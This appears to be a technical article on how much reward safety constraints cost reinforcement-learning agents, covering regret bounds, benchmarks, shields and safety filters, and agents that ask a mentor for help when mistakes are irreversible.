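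The number of episodes spent waiting on the trusted policy is at most of order

H⁴S³A/(τ − c₀)²

for a slack of 1 or less, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, including a logarithm of K, so the waiting period is a one-time cost. It need not be a small one. For a toy problem with ten steps, ten states, four actions and a slack of 1, the formula gives 40 million episodes. This is an upper limit for the worst case, and a real agent may need far fewer.

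After the waiting period, the agent's total regret grows with √K. Earlier algorithms achieved the same growth, but their total violations could also grow with √K. OptPess-LP removes the violations, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of H/(τ − c₀). The extra regret can keep accumulating, but its average per episode shrinks as the number of episodes, K, grows.

If the agent knows that a safe policy exists and what its cost is, but not the policy itself, it cannot rule out violations in the first episodes. Liu and colleagues designed a second algorithm for this case, which aims for a cost slightly below the limit, by a margin that shrinks at about the same rate as its estimation errors. The total violation then stays below a bound that does not depend on K, but in this total, later episodes below the limit offset early ones above it.

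### How often the agent needs the trusted policy

OptPess-LP recalculates its policy over every state, which becomes impractical when there are very many states. Kitamura and colleagues extended the approach to large problems in which a list of d features describes each combination of state and action. They also found a simple rule, which they first explain in a bandit problem, for when to use the trusted policy. The agent runs the trusted policy only when its uncertainty about how safe that policy is exceeds a threshold proportional to ξ, the trusted policy's slack.

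Each such run provides data about the trusted policy and so reduces the uncertainty that triggered it. This can only happen a limited number of times. In the full problem with states, the number of episodes in which the agent falls back on the trusted policy is at most of order

d³H⁴ log(K)/ξ².

This limit only about doubles between 10,000 and 100 million episodes, so its share of all episodes falls about 5,000-fold. If the trusted policy needs an expensive crew of human operators, paying them is a one-time cost.

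In the remaining episodes, the agent looks for the least cautious policy it can justify. It scores policies on reward and safety together, with an adjustable weight on safety. It repeatedly halves the range of possible weights to find a small one that still gives a policy whose pessimistic safety estimate meets the limit. If even the largest weight fails, the agent runs the trusted policy. The computing time does not depend on the number of states. With high probability, every episode stays within the limit.

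The regret is still of order √K/ξ, where ξ is the trusted policy's slack, so halving the slack doubles the bound. Kitamura and colleagues list several other safe algorithms with the same factor of 1/ξ, and in 2025 it was an open question whether any algorithm could avoid it.

### Why some of the loss keeps growing

The agent soon stops needing the trusted policy, but if the best safe policy is exactly at the limit, the agent also has to learn precisely how far it can go without exceeding that limit. Suppose the warehouse robot has a fast policy that moves more parcels but averages sixteen near-collisions per shift, a figure the robot does not know. The limit of ten applies to the expected number, so the robot can choose between the two policies at random before each shift. If it uses the fast policy with a probability of 40% and otherwise uses the trusted one, which averages six, the expected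 number is 0.4 × 16 + 0.6 × 6 = 10.

To be safe, the robot must allow for error in its estimate of the sixteen. Suppose the count typically varies by about four from one fast shift to the next, and the robot adds a margin of two standard errors. After 100 fast shifts, it must plan for an average of 16.8, so it can use the fast policy on only 37.0% of shifts. After 10,000 fast shifts, it plans for 16.08 and can use the fast policy on 39.7%. The shortfall per shift shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of shifts, so the robot misses roughly 100 fast shifts over its first 10,000 shifts and roughly 1,000 over its first million.

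A better learning algorithm could not avoid this pattern. Imagine a second warehouse where the fast policy is more dangerous, but by too little to detect within K shifts. A robot that respects the limit there must hold back just as much in the safer warehouse, because it cannot tell which one it is in. The largest undetectable difference is of order 1/√K, so holding back by that much for K shifts causes regret of order √K. A robot that already knows the fast policy moves more parcels would have nothing to learn without the limit, so the regret comes entirely from keeping violations low. This regret is separate from the permanent loss of the fast shifts that the limit forbids.

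Pacchiano and colleagues proved a more general lower bound for their bandit problem. For any algorithm and a long enough run, there is some problem on which the regret is at least the larger of

d√T/(8e²) and (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²),

where d is the number of features and e is about 2.718. The expression with the slack does not contain T. With r₀ at 0.5, it is only about 2.4 for a slack of 0.1, but about 238 for a slack of 0.01. With ten features and a million rounds, the other expression is about 169, so at the smaller slack the safety limit determines the lower bound.

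The lower bound is most informative when the slack, the margin by which the known safe action clears the limit, is small for the length of the run, T. Pacchiano and colleagues give an example in which the slack shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/8). Every safe learner then has regret of order T^(3/4) on some problem, while an unrestricted learner can keep to √T. If the slack shrinks as fast as 1/√T, regret must grow in proportion to T, so the loss from caution is recurring. For a fixed slack, the upper and lower bounds still don't match. The upper bound multiplies √T by a factor that depends on the slack, while the lower bound requires only a fixed amount of regret from caution.

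### States that lead to trouble

A limit on each step is harder to respect when the agent can reach a state with no safe way out. A car speeding toward a wall may be unable to stop in time even though it has not crashed yet. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every available action might lead to an unsafe state, either directly or through other potentially unsafe states. Their algorithm identifies these states by working backwards from the end of the episode.

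Xiong and colleagues do not assume that the agent knows any safe action, so the agent cannot avoid all violations at the start. It treats states as safe until the evidence suggests otherwise. The total excess over the limit grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by a clear gap, the total stays below a bound that does not depend on the length of the run, apart from logarithms. The harm done while learning is therefore one-time when dangers are easy to recognise and may fade over time when they are borderline. Xiong and colleagues also proved worst-case lower bounds of square-root order for both regret and violations.

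Even the first violation may be unacceptable if it causes a blackout or a road crash. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, designed an algorithm that respects the limit at every step and still has a regret of order √K. The agent must know in advance one safe way through the whole episode, covering every state it might meet on the way. It must also know which states each action can lead to, though not how likely they are.

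Shi and colleagues explain that no safe agent can keep its regret from growing in proportion to time unless it has the list of possible next states. If the agent wrongly believes that a good action might lead to a crash, it never tries the action and never discovers the mistake. In every episode, it loses the difference in reward between that action and the one it takes instead. This recurring loss comes from missing knowledge rather than from the limit. If the agent instead overlooks a crash that an action can cause, it breaks the limit.

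The earlier guarantee for staying close to a baseline in a task without restarts assumed that every policy eventually reaches every state. Hard limits also rule out this assumption, because it would mean that every policy eventually reaches the unsafe states.

### Tiny violations or none

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) examines how the number of episodes an agent needs to find a good policy depends on whether that policy may violate the safety limit. A good policy must earn within a chosen amount ε of the best safe policy. Under relaxed feasibility, its expected cost may exceed the limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no excess.

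For relaxed feasibility, the number of episodes is of order SAH³/ε². This matches the known minimum for learning without any safety limit, so allowing tiny violations makes caution almost free by this measure. For strict feasibility, the number is of order

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²),

where ζ is the slack of the safest policy available. The ratio between the two is H²/ζ². With episodes of ten steps, strict feasibility takes about 100 times as many episodes if ζ is 1 and about 400 times as many if ζ is 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten states, four actions and an ε of 0.5, the formulas give 160,000 episodes with tiny violations allowed. Without them, the figure is 16 million or 64 million.

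The increase comes from the extra precision needed to meet a strict limit. To make sure that the final policy does not exceed the limit, the agent aims for a cost slightly below it. This reduces the reward by up to H/ζ times the margin. To keep the loss below ε/2, the agent must keep the margin below ζε/(2H), which in the example is 0.025 for a ζ of 1 and 0.0125 for a ζ of 0.5. Under relaxed feasibility, an error of about 0.25 would be acceptable. The strict agent therefore has to measure costs ten or twenty times as accurately, which takes 100 or 400 times as much data.

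No algorithm could remove the factor in general, because the strict count matches an earlier lower bound for an easier task, in which the agent can test any action in any state at will.

The zero-violation guarantee applies only to the final policy. Unlike with OptPess-LP, individual episodes during learning may exceed the limit. The final policy runs one of the policies used during learning, chosen at random, so its expected cost is their average, and episodes below the limit offset those above it.

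For a fixed ε, the extra episodes are a one-time cost, because the agent can stop learning once its policy is good enough. It may then lose up to ε in every later episode, as would an unrestricted learner with the same target. If the agent keeps learning for the whole run instead, the theorems on regret and violations together give a total regret about H/ζ times as large as under relaxed feasibility, which is about ten or twenty times in the example. This total grows with √K, so the average extra regret per episode shrinks as the run gets longer.

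## What is still paid after learning is over?

An agent that has finished learning no longer loses reward through ignorance, but it still has to obey its safety limit. If the limit rules out the most rewarding policy, the agent earns less reward than that policy would in every later episode.

### The part of the price that regret omits

Liu and colleagues, who designed OptPess-LP, and a separate group, also Liu and colleagues, who compared strict with relaxed feasibility, both measure regret against the best safe policy. Their regret bounds therefore leave out any reward the agent keeps losing to the safety constraints after it has learned that policy.

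Let G be the gap per episode between the best unrestricted policy and the best safe one. Over K episodes, the price of caution is

C(K) = learning cost + K × G.

The learning cost is the safe learner's regret against the best safe policy, minus the unrestricted learner's regret against the best policy overall. For a run measured in steps, T replaces K and G is the gap per step.

Suppose a delivery robot has a fast policy that earns a reward of 10 per episode with a safety cost of 4, and a slow one that earns 6 with a safety cost of 1. The limit on expected safety cost is 2. If the robot uses the fast policy with probability p, its expected safety cost is 4p + (1 − p), which reaches 2 when p is one third. This mix earns 7.33 per episode on average, 2.67 less than always using the fast policy, and the difference remains however well the robot knows both policies.

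Over a million episodes, the gap adds up to about 2.67 million. If the loss from learning were 100√K over K episodes (an invented figure), it would total 100,000 over the same million, and it would exceed the accumulated gap only in runs shorter than about 1,400 episodes.

Worst-case regret bounds can hide the recurring loss from caution. For ten steps, ten states, four actions and the slow policy's slack of 1, the main term in OptPess-LP's regret bound is about 63,000√K over K episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million episodes, that is 63 million, but the robot could earn at most 10 million. The bound doesn't fall below the recurring loss until the run exceeds half a billion episodes, although a real robot would probably learn much sooner.

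### The price of a tighter limit

If the owner raises the limit from 2 to 3, the robot can use the fast policy two thirds of the time and earn 8.67. If the owner lowers it to 1, the robot must always use the slow policy and earns 6. Each extra unit of permitted safety cost therefore adds 1.33 to the reward. This rate is the limit's Lagrange multiplier. The fast policy exceeds the original limit by 2 units, and 2 × 1.33 gives the gap of 2.67.

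Many algorithms find the best safe policy by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each unit of safety cost. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the fast policy is worth 6 and the slow one 5, so the robot chooses the fast one. With a penalty of 2, they are worth 2 and 4, so it chooses the slow one. At about 1.33 they are worth the same, and any mix of the two does equally well.

The algorithm for strict and relaxed feasibility searches for the right charge in rounds. In each round, it finds the best policy at the current charge, then raises the charge if that policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if the policy falls below. Suppose the charge starts at zero and changes each round by a tenth of the excess or shortfall. The algorithm picks the fast policy seven times, until the charge reaches 1.4. It soon settles into a cycle of one fast choice and two slow ones, which is the best mix.

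The factor H/ζ in the strict feasibility result is an upper bound on the reward lost per unit of tightening the safety constraint. For ten-step episodes and a safest policy with a slack of 1, the bound is 10 per unit, but the delivery robot loses only 1.33.

The reward lost per unit of tightening can change with the limit. If the robot can also stay at the depot, with no reward and no safety cost, then it loses 6 in reward for each unit the owner lowers the limit below 1. Raising the limit above 4 gains no reward. Because an agent can mix policies, the reward lost per unit never falls as the limit tightens. Tightening a limit therefore loses at least as much reward as loosening it by the same amount would gain.

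### When the limit costs nothing or saves money

After learning is over, the limit doesn't reduce performance if the best unrestricted policy already obeys it. This would be true for the delivery robot with any limit of 4 or more, and the multiplier would be zero.

A limit can also save money if accidents are expensive and the reward doesn't count them. Per episode, the best mix incurs 2 fewer units of safety cost than the fast policy and earns 2.67 less reward, so the limit saves money overall if each unit leads to more than 1.33 in repair bills. At 2 per unit, the fast policy nets 2 after repairs and the mix nets 3.33, so the standing cost is −1.33 per episode.

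This depends on the unrestricted robot's reward leaving out the repair bills. If they were included, the robot would eventually choose the slow policy, which nets 4, with or without the limit. A limit only removes options, so it can't raise the highest reward an agent can achieve, though it can still help an agent that would otherwise learn slowly or badly.

### What benchmarks measure

Researchers usually don't know the best policy for a complicated task, so they train agents with and without a safety limit and compare the results. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided simulated robots for this purpose. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used 18 of its tasks, in which a robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. They trained each agent three times per task and set the limit at an average of 25 unsafe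 steps per 1,000-step episode.

The baseline was PPO, a standard learning method that ignored the hazards. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds an adjustable penalty for safety cost, earned 24% of PPO's reward on average and had 2.6% of its excess safety cost. Constrained Policy Optimization kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the excess cost, so it didn't really obey the safety limit.

The missing 76% of reward is a poor estimate of how much reward caution takes away after learning is over. On tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward, although PPO had learned to walk. A safe policy could surely have done better than standing still. Ray and colleagues also tuned the methods by hand and warned that better results might be possible.

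Faster simulators have since made longer tests practical. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO with seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, with ten runs per setting and a safety cost limit of 25 per episode. The table gives the final reward for some tasks, with the safety cost in brackets.

| Task and level | PPO, no limit | PPO-Lagrangian | Best safe-learning method within the limit |
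| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid Velocity, 1 | 5,376 (1,153) | 2,443 (12.0) | PPO-Lagrangian, 2,443 (12.0) |
| Point Goal, 1 | 36.6 (100.4) | 34.3 (24.9) | PPO-Lagrangian, 34.3 (24.9) |
| Point Push, 1 | 64.5 (227.7) | 26.6 (17.6) | FOCOPS, 64.3 (24.4) |
| Humanoid Height, 1 | 5,230 (20.2) | 2,793 (6.4) | PPO-Sauté, 4,848 (17.3) |
| Point Goal, 2 | 30.0 (97.3) | 16.7 (7.3) | FOCOPS, 73.3 (24.6) |

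Humanoid Velocity is the most convincing case of caution reducing reward even after learning is over. The agent earns reward for moving forward but has to obey a speed limit, so the two aims conflict directly. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the speed limit halves and PPO-Lagrangian's reward falls from 2,443 to 844. Better learning might recover some of this loss, but not the reward that requires exceeding the limit.

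In Point Push, by contrast, most of the reward PPO-Lagrangian loses seems to be due to poor learning. FOCOPS, which restricts how each update changes the policy, stayed within the same limit and got almost as much reward as PPO. In a shorter test with three runs, Tomilin and colleagues changed a setting that controls the size of PPO-Lagrangian's updates. Its reward rose from 25 to 81 while its safety cost stayed just under 25. They didn't tune PPO in the same way, so a tuned PPO might still get more reward.

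In Humanoid Height, PPO stayed within the limit without being trained to, so the limit can't explain why PPO-Lagrangian earned 47% less reward. In the second level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned more than twice as much reward as PPO and was also much safer. Since a limit can't raise the best possible reward, PPO must have been far from its own best policy. The measured difference in reward between two trained agents can therefore be larger or smaller than the amount by which the limit lowers the best possible reward.

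Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit reduced reward substantially more than loosening it by the same amount increased it, as expected from mixing policies.

Agents that learn from images also show both a real conflict between reward and safety and poor learning. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. In the easiest version of Remedy Rush, where the agent collects health items and avoids poison, PPO earned a reward of 50.8 with a safety cost of 52.4, while PPO-PID, a safe-learning method, earned 38.2 with a safety cost of 4.9. In Collateral Damage, where the agent shoots at targets and must avoid harming bystanders, PPO earned 78.6 with a safety cost of 41.1, while PPO-PID earned 43.3 with a safety cost of 5.0.

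Better training recovered some of the lost reward. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, agents that started with the easier levels earned a reward of 18.8, compared with 6.7 for agents that trained only on the hardest level for the same total number of steps. The safety cost stayed below 5 in both cases. Looking only at the agents trained directly on the hardest level would therefore overestimate how much reward the safety limit takes away.

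### Filters that stay on

Penalizing unsafe behavior during training influences what an agent learns, but the trained agent can still make a dangerous choice. Some developers therefore add a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two kinds. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely but replaces the action if it is too risky.

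To build either kind, engineers write a simplified model of the environment with only the details relevant to safety. Software then calculates the risk of each action in each state, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The engineers choose a risk limit, such as a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If every action exceeds the limit, a pre-shield permits only the least risky ones.

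Writing the model can take considerable effort and expertise, but that work and the risk calculation need doing only once, before training, as long as the model stays accurate. The shield has to keep checking actions at every step, though this can take little computation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that, for a shield that updates its estimates as the agent runs, the extra computation took less than 15% of training time, even in unoptimised code, and the agents had no crashes.

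Updating a shield takes more computation than looking up stored answers. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) found the largest slowdown for shields that update during execution. But a shield that learns can stop blocking actions that turn out to be safe. In most tests, one data-based shield came close to its most permissive form within 40,000 steps.

The reward an agent loses to a shield depends on how many safe actions the shield blocks. If a shield never let the delivery robot use its fast policy, the robot would earn 6 instead of the 7.33 that the limit permits. It would lose another 1.33 per episode for as long as the shield stayed on.

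*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter need not add any such loss. The proof concerns failures that must never happen, and it assumes a perfect filter that intervenes only if an action could take the agent to a state from which it can't guarantee to stay safe. The agent learns with this filter in place, as if it were part of the environment. The filter makes every policy the agent tries safe and leaves safe policies unchanged, so the best reward the agent can reach with the filter equals the best reward of any safe policy.

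The theorem again compares against the best safe policy, so the safety requirement itself may still lower reward. It also assumes that the perfect filter exists and that the environment's rules don't change. An overcautious filter can reduce reward permanently. In Oh and colleagues' tests on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, filtered agents had no violations during training and finished with rewards at least as high as those of unfiltered agents.

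Developers can lose this benefit if they add the filter only after training. The agent may then keep attempting actions that the filter overrides, and swing back and forth near the edge of the safe region. In simulations and tests on a small real drone, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (*Safety Filtering While Training*, 2024) found that agents perform better when they train with the filter and learn to account for it.

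Filters can even benefit an agent when accidents are heavily penalized. In tests where accidents reduced the reward, Pranger and Könighofer's shielded agents earned high rewards early in training. In a task with an adversary, the unshielded agent's reward stayed low.

### A cooling system with narrow limits

An industrial example shows how hard it is to observe the recurring cost of caution from outside. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind and Google that directly controlled cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions and chose the one that would use the least energy within its safety limits. It discarded actions it was unsure about, and a local control system checked each instruction before carrying it out.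 Human operators could take over at any time.

The developers deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than they could have allowed, acknowledging that this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months, while the number of training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger improvement to learning from more data.

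Both percentages compare the system with the data centres' performance before AI control, so they don't show how much a system with wider limits would have saved. If it would have saved 35%, for instance, then the narrow limits reduced savings by five percentage points, and the published graph would look the same.

The developers planned to widen the limits as the technology matured. A gap caused by a limit lasts only while the limit stays the same, so evidence that justifies loosening the limit can turn a recurring loss into a one-time loss. If the operators halved the remaining gap every year, the total loss would never exceed twice the first year's loss.

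## When mistakes cannot be undone, how long must the agent keep asking for help?

When mistakes are irreversible, an agent needs to keep the chance of even one disaster during the run low, because a low average loss doesn't rule one out. It can reduce that chance by asking a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. Several researchers have proved that such an agent can ask on an ever smaller share of its steps. Whether it ever stops asking depends on how much it knows in advance about the possibilities it faces.

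### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent that runs a chemical plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrecking it with each adjustment. The plant survives T adjustments with probability (1 − 1/100,000)^T, which is about 90% for 10,000 adjustments and about 1 in 22,000 for a million. Even a tiny risk per adjustment makes disaster almost certain over a long enough run if the risk stays constant.

Even a risk that falls towards zero may not fall fast enough to prevent a disaster. The table gives the chance of at least one disaster for three patterns of risk, where t is the step number.

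| Risk at step t | Within 10,000 steps | Within 1 million | Within 100 million | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | almost 100% | certain |
| 1 in 100t | 9.3% | 13.4% | 17.3% | certain |
| 1 in 100t² | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

If the risk at step t is 1 in 100t, the sum of the risks over T steps grows with the logarithm of T. This sum has no upper limit, so disaster is still certain in the end, though it may take an extremely long time. If the risk is 1 in 100t², the sum never exceeds 0.0165, and the lifetime risk can't exceed the sum. A developer who will accept a lifetime risk of 1% can therefore divide that 1% among the steps, or among the stages of a release. An even split over a million steps allows a risk of 1 in 100 million per step.

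Most regret guarantees are far too weak when mistakes cannot be undone. A total loss equal to the square root of the number of steps reaches 1,000 after a million steps. If that loss is the sum of the risks of disaster at each step, even a total of 10 leaves almost no chance of survival.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) turned this arithmetic into a learning problem. At each step, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability that it causes no catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the agent's chance of finishing the whole run without a catastrophe. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own.

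As runs get longer, the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help should both fall towards zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because taking a risk without coming to harm doesn't reveal how large the risk was. It can learn only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues assume that similar situations call for similar actions, so the agent can use those answers for new inputs. If the agent copies what the mentor did for a different input, the added risk is at most a constant, L, times the distance between the two inputs. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably also safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

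This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, regardless of which is safe in the other sections. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without a sudden jump in risk.

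Suppose L is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. If it guesses wrong half the time, it takes the wrong action on about 450,000 steps, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to just over 11, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

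More sections would make the pattern harder to learn but each mistake less dangerous. With a million sections, the average risk of a wrong action is 1 in 4 million, so even an agent that was wrong at every step would have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The proof therefore uses a number of sections between the number of questions and the number of steps.

### Asking when an input is unfamiliar

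The mentor in that proof follows a rule that becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues obtained a positive result by assuming that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. For example, the agent may know that a doctor operates on every spot above a certain size, but not what that size is.

Formally, the class must have a finite VC dimension or a finite Littlestone dimension. Both measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers its rules can produce. If only the VC dimension is finite, as for the doctor's rule, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in a small region.

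The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a list of candidate rules and gives each one a weight.
2. On randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every rule that would have given a different answer.
3. On the other steps, it picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks up the action that this rule recommends.
4. If its stored answers include one in which the mentor took the same action for a similar enough input, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it asks.

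The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the familiarity test limits the risk from each one. Suppose a single number describes each input, the run lasts a million steps, and all constants are one. The agent then asks at random on 10% of steps and treats inputs as similar if they are within 0.0001 of each other. It departs from the mentor's rule on about 100 steps, and each departure adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, so the total added risk is at most about 1%.

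For inputs described by n numbers, the expected number of questions is at most of order

T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

The table applies this formula without constants and logarithms. The share of steps on which the agent asks is in brackets.

| Numbers per input | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2,154 (22%) | 100,000 (10%) | 4.6 million (5%) |
| 2 | 3,981 (40%) | 251,189 (25%) | 15.8 million (16%) |
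| 10 | 8,031 (80%) | 719,686 (72%) | 64.5 million (64%) |

Under this bound, the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls as the run gets longer, but the total number of requests keeps growing. With ten numbers per input, the share falls so slowly that the mentor would still be answering most of the time after 100 million steps. These figures are upper limits, and Plaut and colleagues didn't prove that every safe agent has to ask this often.

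The number of questions rises so steeply with n because the agent needs answers from all over the space of inputs. On a line from 0 to 1, about ten evenly spaced answers put one within 0.1 of any input. If each input is described by ten such numbers, the same spacing requires about ten billion answers.

The limit on the added risk of catastrophe also depends on n. It shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), which for a million steps gives 1% with one number per input but 52% with ten. This leaves out a factor of log T, about 14 here, which would push the second figure far above 100%, so with ten numbers per input the limit guarantees nothing for a run of this length.

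### When a mistake changes everything that follows

The 2024 model is only about avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs. A warehouse robot also has to get work done, and its actions affect which situations it meets next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to such tasks, in which nobody ever resets the agent.

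Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). Without help, it cannot tell which is which. If regret is measured only on the situations an agent is already in, an agent in Hell appears successful, because nothing it can do there would earn more. The researchers instead compare separate runs by the agent and the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret grows at every later step.

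Their agent keeps both the number of questions and the lost reward to an order of

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an agent whose inputs are single numbers asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps, or on about 3% of steps. With ten numbers per input, it asks on about 53% of steps. Both figures are lower than those from the 2024 bound, but the limit on the risk of catastrophe falls a little more slowly as the number of steps grows. After a million steps in the one-number case, that limit is about 3%, compared with 1% under the 2024 bound.

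The guarantee on reward follows from the guarantee on catastrophe. In a run of T steps that each earn at most 1, one bad departure from the mentor's path can lose at most T. If the total risk of such departures is 3%, the expected loss is at most about 3% of T. This risk shrinks as the run gets longer, so the average loss per step shrinks too.

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation, and the agent needs a perfect way to tell how similar two situations are, which nobody has. The proof also assumes that the mentor's advice never goes out of date. They suggest giving the agent a set of demonstrations at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space of situations. The mentor would then do part of the work before the agent is deployed.

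### When the questions can stop

An agent can stop asking altogether if it starts with a finite list of possibilities and each answer rules out at least one. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". With high probability, such a learner never gives a wrong answer, and it says "I don't know" fewer times than a fixed limit, however long it runs.

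Their example is a bar where one regular always starts a fight unless a certain peacemaker is also there. The owner wants to predict from who is present whether a fight will break out, but doesn't know who the two people are. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs. The owner predicts only when all the remaining pairs give the same answer and otherwise waits to see what happens, which rules out at least one pair. After at most 379 such evenings, the owner can always predict correctly. Memorising the outcome for every possible group instead might take more than a million evenings.

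When outcomes are random, the learner needs more observations, but it can still eventually stop saying "I don't know". To estimate a biased coin's chance of landing heads to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, it has to say "I don't know" about 1,060 times and never again after that.

A one-time cost of this kind can still be very large. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no conditions, and an action is safe only if certain ones among them hold, but the learner doesn't know which. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "unsafe" whenever it is unsure and be wrong at most 41 times, but one that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times.

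Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, also uses a finite list of possibilities, but for tasks with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can earn. An agent that keeps exploring at random eventually enters every trap it comes across. Kosoy's agent can instead delegate any step to an advisor, who acts in its place. She assumes the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action.

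The agent starts with several hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It picks one according to how likely it currently seems, and plans for a while as if it were true. Before acting, the agent checks whether the advisor might take the planned action under every hypothesis it hasn't discarded. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor avoids traps. Otherwise the agent delegates. It updates its beliefs after every step and discards hypotheses that have become very unlikely.

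Kosoy measures the length of a run with a discount factor γ, which makes each step's reward count slightly less than the previous step's. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. With high probability, the number of delegations is on the order of the fourth root of this horizon. Ignoring the other factors, that gives about 32 delegations for a million steps and 100 for 100 million. The fourth root grows faster than the logarithm, so this is a fading cost, but the advisor's workload grows very slowly.

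The other factors can be large. The bound rises with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by about 1,000. Kosoy's method also needs a finite number of states, so in a long enough run the agent can ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues designed their agent for a world where exactly the same situation never occurs twice, which is one reason their bound on questions is so much higher.

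Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor. An advisor who picks safe actions at random may earn little, and an agent that always delegated would earn no more. Kosoy's agent learns which safe action is best, so it gets close to the highest possible reward. Its total loss is on the order of the effective horizon to the power 3/4, or about 32,000 for a million steps.

### A pessimist with unlimited possibilities

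*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list of possible worlds, which could include every environment a computer program can simulate. The agent gives each world a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. At each step, it takes the most probable worlds until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy whose worst-case reward across these worlds is highest.

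Such an agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so it has a mentor to learn from. To decide whether to ask for help, it randomly draws one plausible world and one plausible description of the mentor. It lets the mentor act if the mentor would earn more in that world than the agent's worst-case estimate of its own earnings, by more than a random margin. It also lets the mentor act if, whatever it does itself, it can't rule out earning nothing.

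Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They gave no rate for this fall, and the total number of questions depends heavily on it. If the probability at step t were 1/t, the agent would ask about 14 questions on average in a million steps. At 1/√t it would ask about 2,000, and at 1/t² it would ask fewer than two on average, however long it ran. The theorem therefore rules out a standing cost in questions but doesn't establish whether the cost is fading or one-time.

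The safety guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime. For almost any event that has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a second world that is identical to the real one until the event happens, after which all rewards are zero. Until the event happens, all evidence fits both worlds equally well. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering the second world, any action that would cause the event looks worthless.

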